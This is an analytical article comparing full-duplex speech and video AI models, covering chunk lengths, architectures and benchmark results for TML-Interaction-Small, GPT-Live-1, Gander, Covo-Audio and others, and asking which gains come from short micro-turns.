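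By April 2026, other developers had already removed the turn detector, put the conversation on a fixed clock, alternated equal chunks of input and output, and added video to the same sequence. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges part of this history by citing Moshi and other full-duplex speech models. The lab's model has about 30 times as many total parameters as MiniCPM-o 4.5 and uses chunks a fifth as long. It was also trained from scratch, without large encoders, to produce speech itself.

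### Shorter clocks for speech

Some speech-only systems divide time more finely than TML-Interaction-Small does. Tencent's *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose full-duplex version uses chunks of 160 milliseconds. It interleaves the user's stream and its own in a ratio of 1 to 4. The ratio comes from the different rates of the two streams:

user's sound: 6.25 vectors per second × 0.16 seconds = 1

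model's speech: 25 tokens per second × 0.16 seconds = 4

While the model is speaking, each chunk also contains a text token that guides the four speech tokens after it. Each chunk then takes up six positions in the sequence, or 2,250 per minute, which is close to the 2,400 for a micro-turn model with eight audio tokens per micro-turn.

Covo-Audio uses special tokens to change state. It outputs THINK while it is only listening, SHIFT when it takes its turn and BREAK when it stops for an interruption. An engineer could therefore see from the tokens exactly when the model stopped. It learned the timing partly from artificial examples, made by converting ordinary spoken dialogues to two channels and adding interruptions and short acknowledgments at suitable points.

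Lu and colleagues list Covo-Audio among the parallel-stream systems, though its own report describes interleaved chunks. The two families overlap because a model can alternate chunks and still combine several streams inside each one. Thinking Machines Lab also calls its design "multi-stream".

*An LLM Is All You Need* uses 80-millisecond frames, as Moshi does, but produces sound with a second model. In each frame, a language model reads the newest slice of the user's audio and outputs either a piece of a word or a timing token, which marks a pause or the start or end of a silence. A speech model then turns this stream into sound. Both models have to run within the same 80 milliseconds, even during silence, so they may fall behind together even if each is fast enough alone. TML-Interaction-Small has 200 milliseconds for each chunk, two and a half times as long.

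### Longer chunks for video

*DuplexOmni* (June 2026) describes a model that divides time into 480-millisecond slices. While responding, the model can take in new user input and new results from a separate thinking process. Like MiniCPM-o 4.5, it pairs a "thinker", which produces text, with a "talker", which produces speech.

In *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent*, Ji, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe Gander, a system they adapted from MiniCPM-o 4.5 and released in September. They credit Thinking Machines Lab's interaction model as an inspiration for putting all input and output into one stream. Each one-second chunk contains the latest sound and video, a control token and as many text tokens as the model generates. The control token can be "listen", "speak" or "interrupt", and "interrupt" stops a sentence the model has already begun.

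A model that decides once per second is slow to handle interruptions, because up to a second could pass before it reacts to the user's first word.

Gander keeps only the last 128 chunks, or about two minutes, so that its memory doesn't keep growing during a long session. As a result, it can't time longer events from its context alone. If a user asked how long it took to run a mile and the run lasted eight minutes, the start would no longer be in context. Gander's background agent can search stored memories, but it could find the starting time only if it had been saved.

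That agent is an existing coding assistant such as Codex or Claude Code, which Ji and colleagues use without further training. Gander sends it the most recent relevant video frames and a transcript of the request, whereas TML-Interaction-Small sends its background model the whole conversation. While the agent works, the user can change the task or ask a side question that doesn't affect the task.

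Ji and colleagues also describe SeedRealtime, from ByteDance, as a single full-duplex architecture for audio, video and text. They don't give its chunk length.

### GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, when more than 150 million people a week were using the app's voice and dictation features. Free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. GPT-Live processes sound while it generates sound, and it decides "many times per second" whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It passes harder questions to a stronger model, at first GPT-5.5, and keeps talking in the meantime.

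This is the same division of labor as in Thinking Machines Lab's system, but GPT-Live doesn't handle live video. At launch, users needed an older voice mode to talk over video or a shared screen. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, lists audio and text as both inputs and outputs and marks images and video as unsupported.

OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, its frame length or how it arranges the two streams. Ji and colleagues say its architecture is similar to Moshi's. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which announced the developer version on 10 September, says only that one model "reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together". That description fits either parallel streams or short interleaved chunks.

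OpenAI has been more open about the software around the model. Its engineers faced the problem of very long sessions that Thinking Machines Lab is still working on. Uberti and Malkani describe a handover between two copies of the model:

1. The first copy continues the conversation while the system shortens the accumulated context.
2. A second copy reads the shortened version and builds a new KV cache.
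3. The second copy catches up with what was said in the meantime.
4. The system switches to the second copy, without a break in the sound.

A micro-turn model could switch sessions in the same way, but the operator would need enough spare GPU capacity to run two copies briefly.

ChatGPT's screen, parts of its safety system and its usage statistics all require separate messages, so a server also divides the conversation into turns after the fact, using partial transcripts and timing to work out who was speaking when. The newest message's text, timing and even speaker can change as more sound arrives. An "mm-hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a real interjection often should. Finalizing a message too early breaks the record into fragments, while waiting too long delays the transcript. Errors in this process affect the record and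 any feature that relies on it, but they can't make the assistant interrupt anyone.

The API version also reports turn boundaries for software that depends on them, and it lets developers choose the background model, such as GPT-6 Astra or one from another company. OpenAI charges for the voice layer by the minute, at $0.05, which suits a model that runs whether or not anyone is speaking.

### The designs side by side

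| System | Date | Chunk or frame | Takes in | Produces | Parameters | Streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Duplex | 2024 | time slices | text | text | – | interleaved |
| SyncLLM | 2024 | fixed-length chunks | speech | speech | 8 billion | interleaved |
| Moshi | 2024 | 80 ms | sound | speech, text | 7 billion | parallel |
| Covo-Audio, full-duplex version | 2026 | 160 ms | sound | speech, text | 7 billion | interleaved |
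| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | April 2026 | 1 s | sound, video | speech, text | 9 billion | interleaved |
| TML-Interaction-Small | May 2026 | 200 ms | sound, video, text | speech, text | 276 billion, 12 billion active | interleaved |
| DuplexOmni | June 2026 | 480 ms | sound, video | speech, text | – | interleaved |
| GPT-Live-1 | July 2026 | undisclosed | sound, text | speech, text | undisclosed | undisclosed |
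| Gander | September 2026 | 1 s | sound, video | speech, text | about 9 billion | interleaved |

Among the systems with a known chunk length, those that handle only speech use chunks of 160 milliseconds or less, and those that handle video, other than TML-Interaction-Small, use 480 milliseconds or more. TML-Interaction-Small is unusual because it handles video in 200-millisecond chunks, nearly as short as those of the speech-only systems.

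### Does mixing sound with text weaken the language model?

Whatever the chunk length, these designs require a language model to process sound as well as words. Chen and colleagues argue that this weakens the model's language ability, because acoustic codes among the words disrupt the patterns it learned from text about which words tend to follow which. They expect the damage to grow as sound takes up a larger share of the sequence.

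Their own model, TASTE2, attaches one vector of acoustic information to each text token, so its sequence is no longer than the text alone. To compare it with other systems, they used LLaMA-Questions, a set of 300 spoken questions, and calculated

share kept = accuracy with speech / accuracy of the original text model

| System | Original text model | With speech | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 39.0% | 11.6% | 29.7% |
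| Moshi | 75.0% | 62.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama-Omni | 71.7% | 67.3% | 93.9% |
| TASTE2, trained from an instruction-following model | 57.3% | 53.0% | 92.4% |
| TASTE2, with instruction-following added later | 57.3% | 56.3% | 98.2% |

The figures of 29.7% and 83.1% are the main evidence for the objection, but neither comes from a system that alternates chunks. Mini-Omni and Moshi generate text and sound in parallel streams. Chen and colleagues warn that the shares aren't directly comparable, because the figures for other systems come from studies with different text models and prompts. Mini-Omni has only half a billion parameters, so it may have little capacity to spare for sound. Moshi kept a smaller share than TASTE2 but still answered more questions correctly.

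The two versions of TASTE2 make a cleaner comparison because they represent sound in the same way and differ only in how they were trained to follow instructions. One kept 98.2% and the other 92.4%, so part of the loss in such systems can come from training rather than from the arrangement of the sequence.

TASTE2 also does not use a fixed clock. Its sequence advances with the words, so silence adds nothing to it. The working assistant needs a voice-activity detector to detect when the user has stopped speaking, never speaks while the user is speaking, and took 2.7 seconds on average to begin a reply. The design preserves language ability well but loses most of the benefits that micro-turns are meant to provide.

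Evidence from models that interleave is mixed. MiniCPM-o 4.5's results with short chunks support the objection more directly than Chen and colleagues' table does, while Covo-Audio's results weigh against it. Covo-Audio's base model scored 99.4% on a written test of continuing short stories, compared with 98.6% for the text model it came from. Both scores are near the maximum, so the test would probably miss a small loss, but it does rule out a collapse.

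The same model scored 95.7% when the story was spoken and the continuation written, and 83.3% when both were spoken. It had kept its language ability, but that ability was less effective in speech. Of its roughly 2,000 billion training tokens, about 800 billion were pure text and only 5 billion were full-duplex conversation. A model trained on a much larger share of interleaved conversation might lose more of its language ability.

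TML-Interaction-Small didn't start from a text model, so it has no share to calculate. The argument about disrupted patterns is also much weaker here, because the model didn't first learn language without sound and then have to adjust.

The space that sound takes up is still a drawback. With eight audio tokens per micro-turn, the model would process 40 audio tokens per second, while speech contains only three or four text tokens per second. Each text token's worth of speech would be spread over about 11 positions in the sequence, compared with three or four in Moshi and one in TASTE2. The model would have to connect words across longer distances, and training on sound would leave less training for text.

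The lab's results include one indirect check on whether interleaving harms language ability. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, TML-Interaction-Small scored 89.7% in text and 82.1% on a spoken version. GPT-realtime-2.0, a turn-based model from OpenAI, scored 89.6% and 81.7% at its lowest reasoning setting. If interleaving were especially harmful, TML-Interaction-Small should have scored lower. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed its model's size, so either model could be making up for some loss by being larger.

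## What do the tests show about the design?

Thinking Machines Lab compared TML-Interaction-Small with commercial voice models from OpenAI and Google, and its model did much better on tests of timing. The models it beat were all turn-based and also differed from it in size and training data. The results are therefore better evidence for full-duplex conversation than for 200-millisecond chunks in particular.

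### How quickly the model replies

The lab's main figures for spoken conversation come from tests it calls FD-bench. The version numbers match those of the Full-Duplex-Bench series, which Lin, Lian and colleagues began with a test of turn-taking in *Full-Duplex-Bench* (2025). *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) points out that an unrelated benchmark is also called FD-Bench.

In version 1, software plays a recording of a user to the model and records what the model says. *DiffuPlex* (2026) reports 727 recordings. In some the user pauses mid-sentence, and in others the user finishes a turn, interrupts, or talks long enough for a listener to say "mm-hm". The response delay is the time from the end of the user's turn to the start of the reply.

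| Model | Response delay |
|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s |

The figure for OpenAI's model is credible, since the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 1.12 seconds at the same setting, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. But Google's model, also turn-based, was only 0.17 seconds slower than TML-Interaction-Small, less than one 200-millisecond chunk. A turn-based model with a well-tuned turn detector can evidently respond quickly too.

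A model can also achieve a short delay by replying too eagerly. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several full-duplex models on the same benchmark. PersonaPlex replied after 0.35 seconds on average, faster than TML-Interaction-Small, but it wrongly took the turn in 68% of the recordings in which the user had only paused. Freeze-Omni took 0.29 seconds to reply, but it replied to only about a third of finished turns. The lab's comparison gives only the delay from version 1, so it is unclear how often TML-Interaction-Small interrupts people who are thinking.

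### When someone talks over the model

Version 1.5 tests what happens when another voice joins in while the model is speaking. In 200 of its 498 examples, the user interrupts with a new request. In the others, the user says something like "uh-huh" (98), the user talks to somebody else (100), or other people talk in the background (100). *An LLM Is All You Need* explains that a language model then classifies what the tested model did next, for example whether it responded to the new speech or resumed what it was saying.

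TML-Interaction-Small scored 77.8 for average quality. GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 46.8 at minimal reasoning and 47.8 at its highest setting, while Gemini scored 45.5 at high reasoning, according to *Native Interaction Models* and DeepLearning.AI's *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*.

This is roughly what you would expect from the design. A voice-activity detector cancels the reply whatever is said, which is right for an interruption and wrong in the other three situations. A system that stopped every time would be right in 200 of the 498 examples, or 40%. The lab may weight the situations differently in its average, but the two turn-based models didn't score much higher than 40%.

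Training also strongly affects results on this test, even when the architecture stays the same. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) describes a full-duplex model trained to output a special token when a user interrupted. It responded properly to 72% of interruptions and took 0.74 seconds to stop talking. A version trained without the token responded properly to 56% and took 1.90 seconds. Part of TML-Interaction-Small's lead could therefore come from better training examples.

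Results also depend on the test. Artificial Analysis's Conversational Dynamics measure covers turn-taking, pauses, interruptions and interjections such as "uh-huh". GPT-Realtime-2 led that ranking with 96.1%, at the same minimal setting at which it scored 46.8 in the lab's comparison. The two scales aren't comparable, but together the results make it hard to conclude that turn-based models can't handle interruptions.

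Version 1.5 is also limited because its user is a recording, so the model's speech can't change what the user does next. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) paired full-duplex models with each other and found that a model's performance depended on its partner's behavior and on the task. A recording's behavior is fixed, so it tests each model with only one kind of partner.

### Speaking on time and over the user

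The lab wrote two tests for abilities that existing benchmarks didn't cover. In TimeSpeak, the user asks the model to say something at particular times, such as a reminder to breathe every 4 seconds. In CueSpeak, the model has to respond to a cue in the user's speech while the user keeps talking. The lab published the scores in a chart, and *Native Interaction Models* lists them:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning |
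|---|---|---|
| TimeSpeak | 64.7% | 4.3% |
| CueSpeak | 81.7% | 2.9% |

These gaps are too large for a difference in general ability to explain. A turn-based model runs only after the user stops talking. In TimeSpeak the user doesn't speak again, so nothing triggers the second reminder, and in CueSpeak the user stops too late for the model to respond on time.

The scores do not show that the decision to speak has to be made inside the model, because the lab compared its model with an unmodified GPT-realtime-2.0. With a timer calling it every 4 seconds, GPT-realtime-2.0 would probably do well on the breathing reminder. A timer would help less with CueSpeak, because nobody knows in advance when the user will switch to another language.

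TimeSpeak is also a weak test of chunk length, because a model with one-second chunks, such as MiniCPM-o 4.5, gets four chances to speak in every 4 seconds, which is enough for a breathing reminder. CueSpeak is more demanding, since a word supplied a second late may arrive after the user has moved on. The lab published no scores for other full-duplex models on these two tests, so it is unknown how much the shorter chunks helped.

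### Reacting to events on video

To test visual timing, the lab adapted three existing video collections. RepCount-A shows repeated movements such as exercises, and the model has to count them aloud as they happen. In ProactiveVideoQA, the user asks a question in advance, and the model should speak only when the answer appears on screen. In Charades, the model has to speak when a described action begins and again when it ends.

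| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RepCount-A | 35.4% | 1.3% |
| ProactiveVideoQA | 33.5 | 25.0 |
| Charades | 32.4% | 0% |

On ProactiveVideoQA, a model that never speaks scores 25.0 out of 100. GPT-realtime-2.0 did no better than that. TML-Interaction-Small scored only 8.5 points higher than a silent model, which is 11% of the way from 25.0 to a perfect score.

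The Charades score measures how well two stretches of time match:

score = time covered by both / time covered by either

If an action runs from second 10 to second 20 and the model marks it from second 12 to second 22, the two intervals overlap for 8 seconds and together cover 12, so the score is 8/12, or 67%. The lab reports the average over all examples. A model that never speaks marks no interval and scores 0, as GPT-realtime-2.0 did.

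Reaction time also has little effect on the score under this formula. A model that recognized the start and end of that 10-second action perfectly but announced each one 0.4 seconds late would score 9.6/10.4, or 92%. With a delay of 1.4 seconds, it would still score 8.6/11.4, or 75%. The average of 32.4% must therefore be low mostly because the model missed actions, misidentified them or marked them at the wrong time. Running continuously lets the model react, but it is still poor at recognizing what is happening.

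### Results that favor the other models

TML-Interaction-Small led every test of when to speak about a video, but it ranked near the bottom on QIVD, a test of questions about streaming video. It answered 54.0% correctly, and five of the six comparison entries in Thinking Machines Lab's own table scored higher.

The lab doesn't explain the result. The model may lose fine visual detail because it has no image encoder. Its 12 billion active parameters may also be too few, or the competitors may have trained on more video. The QIVD result does show that sampling audio and video five times a second doesn't make a model better at understanding them.

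TML-Interaction-Small also came second on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests reasoning and instruction-following over several turns of spoken conversation. It satisfied all the criteria in 43.4% of conversations, compared with 48.5% for GPT-realtime-2.0 at its highest reasoning setting and 36.1% for Gemini at high reasoning. GPT-realtime-2.0 needs more time at its highest setting, and Artificial Analysis measured a delay of 2.33 seconds even at "high", one level below. TML-Interaction-Small's lower score may therefore be the better result for a conversation at normal speed.

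### Two experiments that would isolate the cause

To learn what micro-turns contribute, the lab would have to run an ablation, a test that changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The announcement doesn't include one for the chunk length or the turn detector.

Restoring the turn detector would be fairly simple. The lab could train a second copy of the model on the same data, but withhold the user's speech until a detector had registered 500 milliseconds of silence. If that copy scored about 47 on version 1.5, the detector would explain nearly all of the 31-point gap with GPT-realtime-2.0. If it scored 70, most of the gap would be due to the model's training or size. Attaching a detector to the finished model would avoid a second training run, but the comparison would be less fair because that model was trained on continuous input.

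The other experiment would train copies with chunks of, say, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 milliseconds. This would test the micro-turn itself, since all four copies would be full-duplex. Other groups have done similar experiments on their own models.

### What other models show about chunk length

The most detailed of these is by Chang and colleagues, who converted two turn-based speech models, Qwen3-Omni and LLaMA-Omni 2, into full-duplex ones at several chunk lengths. They tested timing on Full-Duplex-Bench and general ability on part of VoiceBench, a set of spoken questions and instructions.

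| Converted model | Chunk | Response delay | Pauses it waited through | VoiceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 80 ms | 0.52 s | 21.3% | 70.1 |
| | 160 ms | 0.54 s | 19.0% | 67.8 |
| | 320 ms | 0.71 s | 25.5% | 71.6 |
| | 640 ms | 1.01 s | 55.1% | 71.3 |
| | 1,040 ms | 1.38 s | 61.6% | 73.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | 100 ms | 0.75 s | 74.5% | 34.7 |
| | 200 ms | 0.83 s | 78.2% | 38.1 |
| | 400 ms | 1.02 s | 69.4% | 41.1 |
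| | 800 ms | 1.45 s | 70.8% | 42.0 |

In both models, the delay grew by about 0.9 to 1 second for each second added to the chunk. If TML-Interaction-Small behaved the same way, one-second chunks would raise its delay from 0.40 seconds to 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, about the same as GPT-realtime-2.0's. This estimate extrapolates from two much smaller models, but it makes the response delay the test result most plausibly due to short chunks.

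Chunk length has a less consistent effect on how well models wait through pauses. The converted Qwen3-Omni became about three times as good at this when its chunks grew from 80 to 1,040 milliseconds. LLaMA-Omni 2 did best at 200 milliseconds, but its results varied little. Short chunks evidently don't force a model to interrupt, though some models seem to handle them badly.

General ability improved slightly with longer chunks, by about 3 points for Qwen3-Omni and 7 for LLaMA-Omni 2. Converting Qwen3-Omni to full-duplex lowered its score by much more. The original, turn-based model scored 86.8, at least 13.8 points above any full-duplex version. Some of that loss probably comes from the additional training, which used a few hundred hours of fairly simple dialogue. TML-Interaction-Small was full-duplex from the start, so it may have avoided the loss, but confirming this would require a turn-based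 version for comparison.

These results are much milder than those for MiniCPM-o 4.5, whose scores fell sharply when its chunks shrank from 1 second to 0.1 seconds. Chang and colleagues had adapted the audio encoders to work on short pieces of sound and had given extra weight in training to the rare moments when a model should start or stop talking. The weighting alone made a large difference. With 100-millisecond chunks, LLaMA-Omni 2 took its turn after 100% of finished utterances when trained with the extra weight, but after 62.2% when trained without it.

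Two other groups found that chunks longer than 200 milliseconds worked better in their systems. In *Audio Interaction Model* (2026), 200-millisecond chunks scored 3.41 out of 5 on open-ended requests, with a delay of 258 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, the score rose to 4.28 and the delay to 392 milliseconds. Even longer chunks added delay but barely improved quality. Yang and colleagues tested micro-turns of 300 to 1,800 milliseconds in DuplexCascade, the cascade without a silence detector. Turn-taking was most accurate at 1,200 milliseconds, but they chose 600 to keep the delay down.

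Together, these experiments suggest that short chunks somewhat reduce the quality of a model's output, and that good training can make the loss small. We don't know whether TML-Interaction-Small would answer better with 400-millisecond chunks, but the lab could find out without any new test.

### How GPT-Live-1 compares

The lab's comparison is from May 2026, before OpenAI had a full-duplex model. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than its turn-based GPT-Realtime-2.1 and responded much faster. TML-Interaction-Small beat GPT-realtime-2.0 by 31 points on version 1.5 of the benchmark. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, because the older models differ and OpenAI doesn't say in its summary which version of the benchmark it used.

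Even so, two companies got similar gains after they replaced turns with continuous listening. This makes it more likely that the gains come mainly from full-duplex operation rather than from Thinking Machines' particular design. How GPT-Live-1 divides time is undisclosed, so it might also use short alternating chunks. The visual tests can't be run on it because it doesn't accept video.

An independent test gives a more complicated picture. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, played the same synthesized user speech to seven voice systems, including GPT-Live-1 but not TML-Interaction-Small. The table shows how often the three commercial systems passed each timing test:

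| What the system had to do | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait through a 1.5-second pause | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Start its reply within 2.5 seconds | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Keep going when the user says "ok" or "mhm" | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Address an interruption | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| Say "mm-hm" during a long user turn | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| All timing tests | 86% | 70% | 77% |

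GPT-Live-1's clearest advantages over OpenAI's older model are in the two rows about backchannels, where a system has to listen and speak at the same time. At least one turn-based model did better than GPT-Live-1 on pauses and interruptions. Each row is based on only 20 to 30 recordings, and the interruptions didn't come at the same point in every system's reply.

The overall score of 86% also depends on where the researchers measured the time. They timed each system where a user would hear it, and their connection delayed GPT-Live-1's speech by about 1.5 seconds, which hid its early starts. Timings from the server show that GPT-Live-1 began to speak in 28 of the 30 pauses and often started its answer before the user had finished. With those timings, its timing score fell to 56%. Connection delay could also distort the lab's 0.40-second figure for TML-Interaction-Small, since a change of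 0.2 seconds in the delay would change that figure by half.

He and colleagues also asked each system to correct the user's grammar while the user was still talking, starting 50 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake. None of the seven systems ever did, even when allowed a full second. This was close to impossible for GPT-Live-1, because with its 1.5-second delay it would have had to start correcting before the user made the mistake. TML-Interaction-Small should still be good at this task if its CueSpeak score carries over to other people's tests. Its fastest reactions, estimated earlier at 100 to 300 milliseconds, could just fit inside the window if it recognized the error from the first chunk that contained it.

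Other recent benchmarks test much the same abilities as the lab's own. *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 full-duplex systems through 1,290 trials in English and Chinese, including some in which the system had to speak unprompted. The systems often gave the right response at the wrong time. *DIVE*, from October, includes counting repeated actions on video, which would be a useful check on the RepCount-A result.

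### Can outsiders test the model?

No independent score for TML-Interaction-Small appears to have been published, probably because outsiders can't use it. In mid-July, Fortune (2026) still described interaction models as something that Mira Murati, the lab's founder, was trying to build. As of early December, the lab doesn't seem to have announced either the limited preview it promised in May or the wider release it planned for 2026.

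The lab has since released Inkling, a related system that anyone can download, but it can't speak, so none of these tests can be run on it. GPT-Live-1, by contrast, opened to developers on 10 September, and He and colleagues tested it the next day.

When Thinking Machines Lab offered research grants in May, it listed evaluating real-time interaction as the first topic and called for "independent, fair evaluations" from the research community. Researchers can build such tests without the model, but they need access to it to check the lab's scores.
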